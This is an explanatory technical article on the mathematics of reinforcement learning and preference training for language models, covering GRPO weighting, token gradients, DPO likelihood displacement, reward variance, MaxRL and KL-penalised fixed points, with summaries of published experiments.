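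By the formula, if $y$ has a negative advantage, another response gains probability only if its own probability is above $Q - \pi(y)$. $Q$ can never exceed the probability of the most likely response, so that response always gains when training penalises a different one. Less likely responses often lose probability. The threshold is higher when the penalised response is rarer. In the example, a penalty on a very rare response would help only C, the only response with a probability above about 0.425. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named this the squeezing effect in work on fine-tuning with fixed examples and preference pairs.

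When the samples come from the current policy, squeezing limits itself to some extent. A wrong answer with a probability of one in a million is almost never sampled, so training almost never penalises it. If a fixed dataset contains that answer, training can lower its probability on every pass through the data, regardless of how likely the current policy is to produce it.

### More weight on successes or on failures?

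Developers can choose how strongly each success and each failure counts. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compare many published choices by writing the average update for a prompt as

$$m_S\, g^+ - m_F\, g^-, \qquad m_S = p\,w_S, \qquad m_F = (1-p)\,w_F$$

where each success has weight $w_S$, each failure has weight $-w_F$, and $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the average log-probability gradients of good and bad responses. If the weights are rewards minus their mean, then $w_S = 1-p$ and $w_F = p$, so both $m_S$ and $m_F$ are $p(1-p)$, the same totals as in the free-logit example.

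For one prompt and an exact average, changing the balance between the success and failure weights doesn't change the direction of the update. Log-probability gradients average to zero over the policy's responses, so the expression above always equals $(w_S + w_F)\nabla p$. Doubling the weight of failures in the running example, from −0.2 to −0.4, multiplies every logit gradient by 1.2 and keeps their proportions the same. If the balance matters in practice, it must be because of something this calculation leaves out. The groups may be small, the samples may come from an older policy, or the new weights may change how much each prompt contributes to the update. For instance, doubling the failure weight multiplies a prompt's gradient by $1 + p$, which gives relatively more weight to prompts that the policy already solves.

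The balance between successes and failures seems to matter in practice. Decugis and colleagues trained two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, on 25,000 competitive programming problems with a reward of 1 for a correct program. They varied the balance by dividing the failure weight by a constant δ. When successes dominated (δ above 1), the policy's entropy, the average of $-\ln \pi$ over its outputs, collapsed quickly. They attribute this to correct solutions being few and similar, while failures vary widely. When failures dominated (δ below 1), entropy stayed high and early progress was fast, but the gains later faded. In those runs, the output layer accounted for up to 90% of the total change in the model's parameters, and most of its change lay along a single direction.

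Their theoretical explanation for the loss of entropy is less convincing than their experiments. It contains a term proportional to $m_S - m_F$, which would disappear from an exact calculation because adding a constant to every response's weight leaves the average gradient unchanged. The term also has the wrong sign for their interpretation, since the printed formula implies that extra weight on successes would raise entropy rather than lower it.

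The FADE method changes the weights as training proceeds. It multiplies the usual reward-minus-mean weight by $(1-\bar r)^{\alpha-1}$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the batch, and divides the weight of failures by δ. Both α and δ follow running averages. α is 3 while the overall success rate is below one third and falls to 1 by the time the rate reaches 60%, so training concentrates on hard problems early on. δ stays at 1 until entropy drops below a target, then declines to a minimum of 0.3, so failures count up to 3.3 times as much.

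The table shows their results on 454 problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark. The percentages are the rates of solving a problem in one attempt and at least once in 100 attempts.

| Weights | 7B, one attempt | 7B, 100 attempts | 32B, one attempt | 32B, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 37.5 | 69.0 |
| GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
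| Failures doubled (δ = 0.5) | 35.7 | 60.5 | – | – |
| Fixed focus on hard problems (α = 2) | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

FADE also reached its best one-attempt score 20,000 steps earlier than the fixed α = 2 weighting on the smaller model and about 2,000 steps earlier on the larger one. Most of its advantage over GRPO on the 7B model comes from the focus on hard problems, since the fixed weighting scores nearly as well in one attempt. The 7B one-attempt scores have reported standard deviations of 1.0 for FADE and 2.4 for GRPO, but these reflect repeated sampling of answers rather than repeated training runs. FADE was not the best on every test. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the 32B model scored 64.6% with FADE and 70.3% with another of the team's fixed weightings.

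### Which tokens carry the update

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is a sum over tokens too. In GRPO every token in a response receives the response's advantage. At each position, the model computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the update to the sampled token's logit is proportional to

$$(1 - \pi_k)\,A$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability the model gave that token. A token with probability 0.99 gets a direct push of $0.01A$, and one with probability 0.2 gets $0.8A$. Take a 100-token answer in which 95 tokens had a probability of 0.99 and five had a probability of 0.2. The five uncertain tokens supply 4.0 of the total push of 4.95, or 81%.

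This is the opposite of the pattern for whole responses, where common responses have the larger logit gradients. The patterns differ because the factor $\pi(y)$ in a response's gradient reflects how often training draws that response, while $1 - \pi_k$ applies to a token that training has already drawn. Averaged over draws, a token's logit gradient is also its probability times its advantage, which is the expected reward after that token minus the expected reward at that position.

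*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares the gradient from tokens in a given probability range with the gradient from all tokens, in GRPO-style training on mathematics without a KL penalty. The norm, or length, of the gradient was 409% of the full gradient's norm when computed only from tokens with a probability below 0.2, and 50% when computed only from tokens above 0.8.

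A group of tokens can have a larger gradient norm than all the tokens together because gradients are vectors and can cancel. A vector of length 4 pointing north and one of length 3 pointing south add up to a vector of length 1. If the groups' gradients add up to the full gradient, the gradient from tokens outside the low-probability group must point largely the other way and have at least 309% of the full gradient's norm. Tokens with probability above 0.8 supply only 50%, so those between 0.2 and 0.8 would need at least 259%. But the paper doesn't state whether each group's gradient was averaged over its own tokens or over all tokens. Averaging over a small group would inflate its norm even without cancellation. The measurement is good evidence that low-probability tokens have large gradients, but it doesn't show that they account for four times the total learning.

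The same researchers split the gradient by the sign of the advantage. The positive-advantage part had 122% of the full gradient's norm, and the negative-advantage part had 92%. If the two parts add up to the full gradient, they must point about 126 degrees apart. In an exact average for one prompt with rewards of 0 and 1, both parts would point in the same direction, with good samples supplying a fraction $1-p$ of the gradient and bad samples a fraction $p$, so the percentages would add up to 100 rather than 214.

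Small samples could produce this conflict. When correct and incorrect solutions share steps, the correct ones raise the probability of those steps while the incorrect ones lower it. Much of the gradient's positive and negative parts then cancels, leaving the difference between the solutions. The average angle to the full gradient was 28 degrees for the negative part and 40.5 degrees for the positive part. The researchers conclude that correcting errors steers training more than reinforcing successes does.

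Improbable tokens' share of the gradient also depends on how often training reuses each batch of samples. To correct for older samples, GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it drops the token's update once that ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. A small change in logits alters the ratio roughly in proportion to $1 - \pi_k$, so improbable tokens reach the limit sooner. With 16 updates per batch, one common version of GRPO dropped 35–50% of tokens with probabilities below 0.4 and 5–15% of those above 0.8.

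That helps to explain why two earlier studies disagreed. One, which made two updates per batch, found that training improved when it damped the updates of improbable tokens. The other, which made 16, found that training improved when it used only the tokens at which the model was most uncertain, which tend to be improbable. With two updates, improbable tokens dominate the gradient and add noise. By 16, the limit has removed many of the least stable ones. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* measured the gradients and found that the dominant group of tokens changes as updates accumulate, which supports this explanation. It proposes a wider limit for groups of tokens whose ratios vary more. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.0% to 38.7% with 16 updates per batch, and from 38.7% to 39.9% with two.

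### Likelihood displacement

When each response has its own free logit, changing one response's logit affects the probabilities of the others only through normalisation. In a network, the probabilities of responses with similar internal representations also rise and fall together, which can lower the probability of the response that training is supposed to favour. The clearest evidence comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed as an alternative to reinforcement learning. DPO needs no separate reward model and trains on a fixed set of response pairs instead of drawing samples during training. Each pair has a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$, and DPO increases the margin $\ln \pi(y^+) - \ln \pi(y^-)$ relative to the reference.

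The margin can grow even when both responses become less likely, provided the probability of $y^-$ falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses both dropped after DPO, on both training and test data.

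If each response had its own freely adjustable logit, a step that increases the margin would raise the logit of $y^+$ and lower that of $y^-$ by the same amount. The log-probability $\ln \pi(y^+)$ would then change at a rate of $1 - \pi(y^+) + \pi(y^-)$, which is always positive. Displacement must therefore come from parameters that the responses share.

Razin and colleagues found that DPO can lower the preferred response's probability even with one training prompt and single-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred tokens. They then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt at a time, recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, and averaged it over ten prompts.

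| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Tokens with opposite or different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it output "Yes". To see how, suppose the model's hidden state is a single number $h$, and each token's logit is $h$ times a fixed number: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training widens the margin between "No" and "Never" by raising $h$, which lowers the logit of "Never" faster than that of "No" but also raises the logit of "Yes". If $h$ increases by 1, "No" might fall from a probability of 0.85 to 0.53 and "Never" from 0.05 to 0.01, while "Yes" rises from 0.10 to 0.46. The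 margin has grown as intended, but nearly all the probability that "No" lost has gone to "Yes".

Real models use vectors with thousands of components instead of a single number, but the mechanism is the same. Separating two tokens moves the internal state along the difference between their vectors. If the tokens are similar, the part their vectors share cancels, and the difference may align better with a third token's vector than with the preferred token's.

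For longer responses, the similarity of the internal states matters as well. Razin and colleagues sum the model's hidden states over each response's positions, giving vectors $H^+$ and $H^-$, and compute the score

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses as more alike. In the experiments, the score identified the training pairs that caused the most displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

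A fall in the preferred response's probability does not necessarily lower the good-response probability $p$. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell to 0.03, but the main gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes" or "Yes" with a leading space, which would all belong to the good set. They call such displacement benign, and catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses. In their most serious example, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, and its refusal rate on a set of unsafe prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a term that directly rewards the preferred responses.

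### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

These displacement results concern fixed pairs and don't carry over unchanged to reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues' analysis covers pairs that the model wrote before training, but the training loss still depends on only two responses per prompt, and their probabilities don't determine $p$. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no KL penalty, the exact policy gradient for a prompt points along $\nabla p$, so a small enough step along it can't lower $p$ on that prompt, regardless of how the responses share parameters.

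Sampling fresh responses during training also helps correct mistakes that a fixed set of pairs doesn't cover. If "Yes" gained probability at the expense of "No" during reinforcement learning, the policy would soon produce "Yes", the reward would be low, and the next updates would reduce its probability. In DPO, no pair in the example contains "Yes", so the loss opposes its rise only through the reference's weak effect on the margin.

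GRPO gives every token in a failed solution the same negative advantage, even though the solution may contain nine correct steps and only one error. If a successful solution in the same group shares the correct steps, its positive advantage largely cancels the penalty on them. If the group's successful solutions use different steps, nothing offsets the penalty, and other good solutions that use the penalised steps can lose probability too. A larger group is more likely to include a successful solution that shares the correct steps, but giving failures extra weight makes the penalty harder to offset.

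## Why does the probability sometimes hardly move?

On some prompts, the probability of a good response hardly changes over thousands of training steps. The likely responses may have nearly equal rewards, the good responses may be too rare to appear in the samples, or the reward and the penalty may already balance. A remedy for one of these causes may not help with another. For example, lowering β changes the probability if the reward and penalty were balanced, but doesn't help if the policy never produces a good response.

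### Why similar rewards give a small gradient

The policy gradient weights each response's log-probability gradient by its advantage. If all the likely responses have nearly the same penalised reward, their advantages are close to zero and the gradient is small. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a bound for a single prompt:

$$\|\nabla J\| \le 6\,M^{1/3}\,T\,\Gamma\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(\rho)^{1/3}$$

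Here ρ is the penalised reward, which must lie between −M and M for some M above 1, and T is the maximum response length in tokens. Γ is the largest factor by which a small parameter change can alter the logits at any position.

The proof splits the responses into those whose penalised reward is within $c$ of the mean and the outliers, which are further away. By Chebyshev's inequality, the outliers have total probability at most $\mathrm{Var}(\rho)/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4MT\Gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\rho)/c^2$ to the gradient. Once we set the outliers' penalised rewards to the mean, no choice of token can change the expected penalised reward by more than $2c$, so the rest of the gradient is at most $2T\Gamma c$. Choosing $c = (M\,\mathrm{Var}(\rho))^{1/3}$ and adding the two parts gives the bound.

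A shorter argument gives a tighter one. Subtracting the mean from ρ leaves the gradient unchanged, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|\nabla J\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_\pi(\rho)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi\|\nabla \ln \pi(y)\|^2} \le \Gamma\sqrt{T\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(\rho)}$$

The last step works because a response's log-probability gradient is a sum over its tokens. The products of different tokens' gradients average to zero, and each token adds at most Γ² to the sum's average squared length. In the running example with free logits, T and Γ are both 1 and the variance at the start is 0.16. The gradient's length is 0.18, while the upper limit is 0.4 from Cauchy–Schwarz and about 3.3 from the published bound.

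Neither bound depends on the mean reward, so a policy that is nearly always wrong can have as small a gradient as one that is nearly always right. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no penalty, the variance is $p(1-p)$, the factor that appeared in the gradient of $p$. High variance doesn't guarantee fast progress, because good and bad responses may have similar log-probability gradients.

Razin and colleagues show that a small initial gradient can't grow quickly during training as long as Γ stays bounded. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the initial policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. Making $V$ a thousand times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold, or about 32-fold in their sharper result for policies with one free logit per response.

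Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had already proved the gradient bound without a KL penalty. They point out that Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the combined gradient of a batch and a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes little compared with the others. They also tested the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base on GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks. In three of its seven datasets, many prompts had almost no spread in reward despite a low average reward, and reinforcement learning had little effect on them.

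### Accurate rewards can still be slow

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores A and B at 0.05 and C and D at 0 ranks every good response above every bad one, but with natural gradients and no penalty the log-odds rise by only 0.05 per unit of time. Another model scores A at 1, B at 0.1, C at 0 and D at 0.2. It wrongly ranks D above B, but the log-odds initially rise at a rate of 0.725, more than fourteen times as fast.

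Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 20 would more than close this gap. But rescaling to a standard spread doesn't help if the large score differences are between responses the policy almost never produces, or occur only on other prompts.

For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow. They also construct one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but scores a single good response much higher than the rest. With that model and a small enough β, training takes time at most proportional to 1 over the good response's starting probability. Both constructions assume one free logit per response. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models generally train slowly. Accuracy is enough for best-of-N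 sampling, where a developer draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, because only the ranking matters.

The best reward model can also depend on the starting policy. Suppose one reward model gives a score of 1 only to A, and another only to B. In the running example, A has three quarters of the good probability, so the log-odds initially rise at a rate of 0.75 with the first model and 0.25 with the second. If the probabilities of A and B were swapped in the starting policy, the second model would be faster. Razin and colleagues prove a more extreme version in which each of two reward models is fast for one group of policies and arbitrarily slow for another, even though all the policies start with the same true expected reward.

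### Comparing reward models in practice

To test the theory, the researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained five other reward models on its judgements. The five differed in the share of prompts with on-policy comparisons, which are comparisons between the starting policy's own responses. For the remaining prompts, the comparisons used responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The researchers made a sixth reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which gave it low variance but kept its accuracy perfect.

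They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with each reward model for six epochs. They used β = 0.05 and two samples per prompt, and repeated each run three times. The table lists each reward model's properties for the starting policy.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy comparisons | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
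| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers rescaled each reward to a variance of 1 across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. The variances in the table are averages within prompts, so each is roughly the share of the total variation that occurs between responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts cancel in the advantage and don't affect learning. They make up about three quarters of the variation in ArmoRM's scores.

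After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training. Variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in ArmoRM's score, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the rise in ArmoRM's score, at 0.94. Training on the perfectly accurate model with low variance raised ArmoRM's score much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on ArmoRM's own score also raised that score more slowly than training on one of the learned reward models. With longer training, gains from the learned models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

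These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. The correlation between reward variance and the rise in true reward, as scored by ArmoRM, was also weaker in other experiments. It was 0.41 with the smaller Pythia-1B, and 0.26 when the researchers also changed the data for the initial fine-tuning. After that change, though, the five trained reward models had very similar variances, so differences in variance could explain little.

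Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four public reward models. The reward model that raised true reward the most differed between starting policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and true reward rose less than with other reward models.

### Good responses that never appear in the samples

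Even a perfect checker can't help if the policy produces no good responses for it to reward. If $p$ is 0.001 and training draws a group of 16 responses, the probability that none is good is $0.999^{16}$, or 98.4%. All the responses then score 0, so subtracting the group's mean leaves every reward-based advantage at zero. On average, one group in 63 contains a good response. Training would have to draw about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of at least one good one.

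If $p$ is one in a million, 1,000 groups of 16 responses have a 1.6% chance of containing a good one. The exact gradient still points towards good responses, but a run of ordinary length will probably never sample one. Until it does, $p$ can rise only when updates from other responses or prompts change shared parameters.

Low variance can slow training even without this barrier. In controlled experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward rose extremely slowly even though a lack of exploration was not the problem. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding an entropy bonus did not adequately fix this. A short period of supervised fine-tuning worked better. It directly increases the probability of a written example, however rarely the policy produces it, which gives later reinforcement learning some successes to build on. For some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the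 prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

### Distinguishing a stall from a balance

The probability stops moving once training reaches the optimum. Every response then has the same penalised reward, so the gradient is zero. In the running example at β = 0.5, the variance of the penalised reward is zero at the optimum, while the variance of the raw reward has risen from 0.16 at the start to 0.228.

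A policy can be far from its optimum even when the variance of its penalised reward is small. If $p_0$ is 0.001, β is 0.1 and the reward gap is 1, the variance at the start is only 0.001, but the optimal probability of a good response is 0.957. To find out why the probability has stalled on a prompt, a developer can draw a large sample from the current policy, judge the responses independently of the reward, and record each one's reward and log ratio to the reference.

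| Cause | Good responses in the sample | Rewards of good and bad responses | Log ratios to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards too close together | Present | Nearly equal | Similar for good and bad |
| Good responses too rare | Absent or almost absent | Too few good responses to compare | Similar among the sampled responses |
| Reward and penalty in balance | Present unless $p^*$ is tiny | Clearly different | Higher for good responses by Δ/β |

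The three causes can overlap. If the reward gap is small compared with β, good responses gain little even at the optimum, so the policy may also be close to its balance. If good and bad responses are both common and their penalised rewards clearly differ, none of the three applies. The developer should then check whether the responses' gradients cancel or the steps are too small.

The sample needs to be much larger than an ordinary training group. A prompt with $p = 0.01$ produces no successes in 85% of groups of 16, whereas finding no successes in 1,000 samples puts $p$ below about 0.003 with 95% confidence. The success rate alone is also not enough. *LearnAlign* (Li et al.) chooses training problems using the weight $p(1-p)$. This weight is equally small for a mastered prompt and an impossible one, and it doesn't show whether the reward and the KL penalty are balanced at an intermediate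 success rate.

### Giving hard prompts more weight

For binary rewards, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the average of $\ln p$ over prompts instead of the average of $p$. The gradient of $\ln p$ is $\nabla p / p$, so a prompt with a 1% success rate contributes a gradient a hundred times as large as under the usual objective. In terms of the gradient gap, $\nabla \ln p = (1-p)(g^+ - g^-)$, which lacks the factor $p$ that makes ordinary gradients small on hard prompts.

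The exact gradient is hard to estimate from a few samples, so the method, MaxRL, approximates it. The logarithm has the expansion

$$\ln p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

where $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives the usual objective, apart from a constant. With $N$ samples per prompt, MaxRL's average update is the gradient of the first $N-1$ terms, so drawing more samples brings the objective itself closer to $\ln p$. The change to the code is small. MaxRL subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by that mean, or makes no update if there were no successes. With one success in 16, the division multiplies the usual weights by 16, compared with 4.1 for GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

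The next table gives the resulting weight on $\nabla p$.

| Success rate p | Usual objective | MaxRL, 16 samples | Exact ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 14.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 14.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the earlier example with one good and one bad response, raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.5 took 54 units of time with ordinary gradients. It takes 5.4 with MaxRL's average update for 16 samples, and 2.8 with the exact $\ln p$. Going from 0.5 to 0.99 still takes 51 units with $\ln p$, compared with 54 for ordinary gradients, so nearly all the benefit is on hard prompts. MaxRL gives each success more weight, but a group without a success still produces no update, and at $p = 0.001$ that happens in 98.4% of groups of 16.

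The first experiments used image classification, where training can also maximise $\ln p$ exactly. The usual objective made almost no progress from a low initial success rate, while MaxRL came close to the results of exact training with enough samples. On randomly generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze did better than the usual objective with 128, and with 16 it did better than GRPO with 128.

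On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 360-million-parameter model at first improved more slowly with MaxRL than with the other methods. Those methods peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them after about 30. In larger runs with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports single-attempt accuracy similar to or better than GRPO's on four mathematics benchmarks. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's success rate over many attempts. Throughout the run, they also produced at least one correct answer on a larger share of training prompts, as we would expect if the extra weight raises the probability of correct answers to hard prompts.

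Giving extra weight to rare successes is risky if the checker makes mistakes, because the prompts that gain the most weight are those where an accepted answer is most likely to be wrong. Suppose a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, and a batch contains one prompt the model solves half the time and one it can't solve at all. Every accepted answer to the second prompt is then wrong. Before any baseline is subtracted, these wrong answers make up about 2% of the total weight on accepted answers under the usual objective, 13% with MaxRL and 16 samples, and 50% with the exact $\ln p$.

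### What a wider reward scale changes

One remedy for rewards that are too close together is to multiply them all by a constant $c$ above 1. This multiplies the variance by $c^2$ and, at the start of training, the gradient by $c$. It also moves the end point, just as dividing β by $c$ would. In the running example at β = 1, multiplying the rewards by 4 makes training start four times as fast and end with $p = 0.932$ instead of 0.405. Multiplying β by 4 as well would restore the original end point, but the two changes together are equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 4.

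Using $\ln p$ with a KL penalty also changes the final probability, because the effective reward gap becomes $1/p$. At β = 1, the running example would end at $p = 0.58$.

Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so a wider reward scale may change the end point without speeding up training much. Scaling the rewards also amplifies noise as much as signal, and when the true gradient is small, random variation between samples can dominate the estimate. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling rewards didn't change the pattern of their results. They suggest combining scaling with more samples per prompt, or training the reward model to leave larger margins between responses. Larger margins would also increase Δ/β, so keeping the same end point would still require raising β.

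## What do GRPO and practical forms of the KL penalty change?

The analysis so far has used a fixed reward and an exact KL penalty. GRPO rescales the reward as the policy improves, and training code estimates the penalty from a few sampled responses. Both can change where the probability of a good response settles, even if β stays the same.

### How GRPO rescales a binary reward

With rewards of 0 and 1 and a large group, the mean that GRPO subtracts from each reward is $p$, and the standard deviation it divides by is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A success and a failure therefore receive the weights

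$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The difference between the two is the effective reward gap, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4, the gap is never below 2.

| p | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Effective gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.95 | −0.10 | 10.05 |
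| 0.2 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | −2.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | −9.95 | 10.05 |

If the penalty stays outside the division, as it does in standard GRPO, the policy behaves as if the reward gap were still 1 and the penalty weight were $\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is at most half the β the developer chose, and it shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

GRPO's average update from the reward is $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives extra weight to prompts the policy nearly always fails and to those it nearly always solves. Maximising $\ln p$ gives extra weight only to prompts the policy nearly always fails.

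Real groups are too small to produce the largest gaps in the table. For groups of $N$ responses, the average update corresponds to a gap of $\mathbb{E}[s]/(p(1-p))$, where $s$ is the group's standard deviation. As $p$ approaches zero, this gap approaches $\sqrt{N-1}$, or 3.9 for groups of 16. At $p = 0.01$, groups of 16 give a gap of 3.7 rather than 10.05, because 85% of them contain no success and contribute nothing to the update.

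### Repeated optimisation with a moving scale

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out what happens if training alternates between two steps. It first measures $p$ under the current policy and fixes the weights, then fully optimises the KL-regularised objective with those weights. The penalty always refers to the original reference. Each round is then an ordinary problem with a two-valued reward, so the log-odds formula gives

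$$\ln\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}$$

In the running example at β = 1, the gap in the first round is 2.5, which raises the log-odds from −1.386 to 1.114 and $p$ to 0.753. At that value of $p$ the gap is only 2.32, so the second round ends with $p$ at 0.717. The third ends at 0.697, and $p$ eventually settles at about 0.681. With unscaled rewards, the same β would give 0.405.

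A fixed point is a value of $p$ that a round leaves unchanged. Mroueh proves that every fixed point exceeds $p_0$, provided that $p_0$ is strictly between 0 and 1. The gap is always positive, so every round ends above the reference's success rate, although it may end below the previous round's. Because the gap is at least 2, each round ends with log-odds at least $2/\beta$ above the reference's. In the example, this means that $p$ can't end below 0.649.

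Near a fixed point $p^*$, each round multiplies the remaining distance by about

$$\frac{2p^*-1}{2\beta\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)}}$$

The sequence converges from nearby starting values if this factor is between −1 and 1, so β must exceed $|2p^*-1|/(2\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)})$. (Mroueh's version includes a small constant that prevents division by zero.) At $p^*=0.681$, the factor is 0.39. If $p^*$ is below one half, the factor is negative and values from successive rounds fall on alternate sides of the fixed point.

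For example, with $p_0 = 0.001$ and β = 5, the fixed point is 0.0086, but the success rate does not converge to it because that would need β above 5.3. The sequence begins 0.36, 0.0015, 0.15, 0.0018. A low success rate produces a large gap and therefore a big jump. The higher success rate then produces a small gap, and because the next round starts its calculation from the original reference, the success rate falls most of the way back.

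A higher starting rate does not always lead to a higher final rate. At β = 1, a prompt that starts above 25.6% has no fixed point short of near-certainty, so its rate climbs towards 100%. A prompt that starts at 1% also reaches near-certainty, because its first gap is 10.05, which takes it to 99.6% in the first round. The running example starts between these two rates and stops at 68.1%.

Some of this behaviour comes from optimising fully before measuring $p$ again. If training updates the weights after every small natural-gradient step, the log-odds follow

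$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} - \beta(\ell - \ell_0)$$

The balance points are the same as the fixed points, but the policy moves continuously and can't jump over one. The prompt that starts at 1% therefore stops at the first balance point it reaches, 0.146. Small groups also create balance points that the exact formula lacks. For a prompt with $p_0 = 0.3$ and β = 1, the exact gap grows fast enough near $p = 1$ to exceed the penalty, but with groups of 16 the gap and the penalty balance at about 0.84.

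### Clipping and the test on school mathematics

Mroueh's analysis leaves out clipping, which GRPO uses to limit how far one batch of samples can move a probability. He says extending the results to clipped objectives is technically challenging. But for a single prompt with a two-valued reward, we can calculate the effect of clipping directly if the limit applies to whole responses.

Suppose the clipping limit is 20%. In the first round of the running example, successes stop contributing to the update once good responses are 1.2 times as likely as at the start of the round, at $p = 0.24$. Failures, with a weight of 0.5, keep raising $p$ until the penalty balances them at $p = 0.292$. The next five rounds end at 0.350, 0.420, 0.504, 0.604 and 0.659, and $p$ approaches 0.681 from below. Clipping prevents the overshoot in this example but doesn't change the end point, because each round measures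 the limit from a new policy. Real code clips each token separately, so these numbers are only a guide.

To test the theory, Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on the GSM8K school mathematics problems with β = 0.1. The average success rate, estimated from 50 samples for each of 1,319 test questions, rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate rose quickly to 100% on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly moved on those where the starting model had never succeeded.

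The improvement agrees with the theorem, but the run can't have been near its fixed points. At β = 0.1, each full round adds at least 20 to the log-odds. A question that starts at 2% should end above 99.99999%, but most of the test questions were far below that. Mroueh finds that the gap between measured and predicted rates narrows during training and then levels off, which he attributes to statistical and optimisation errors.

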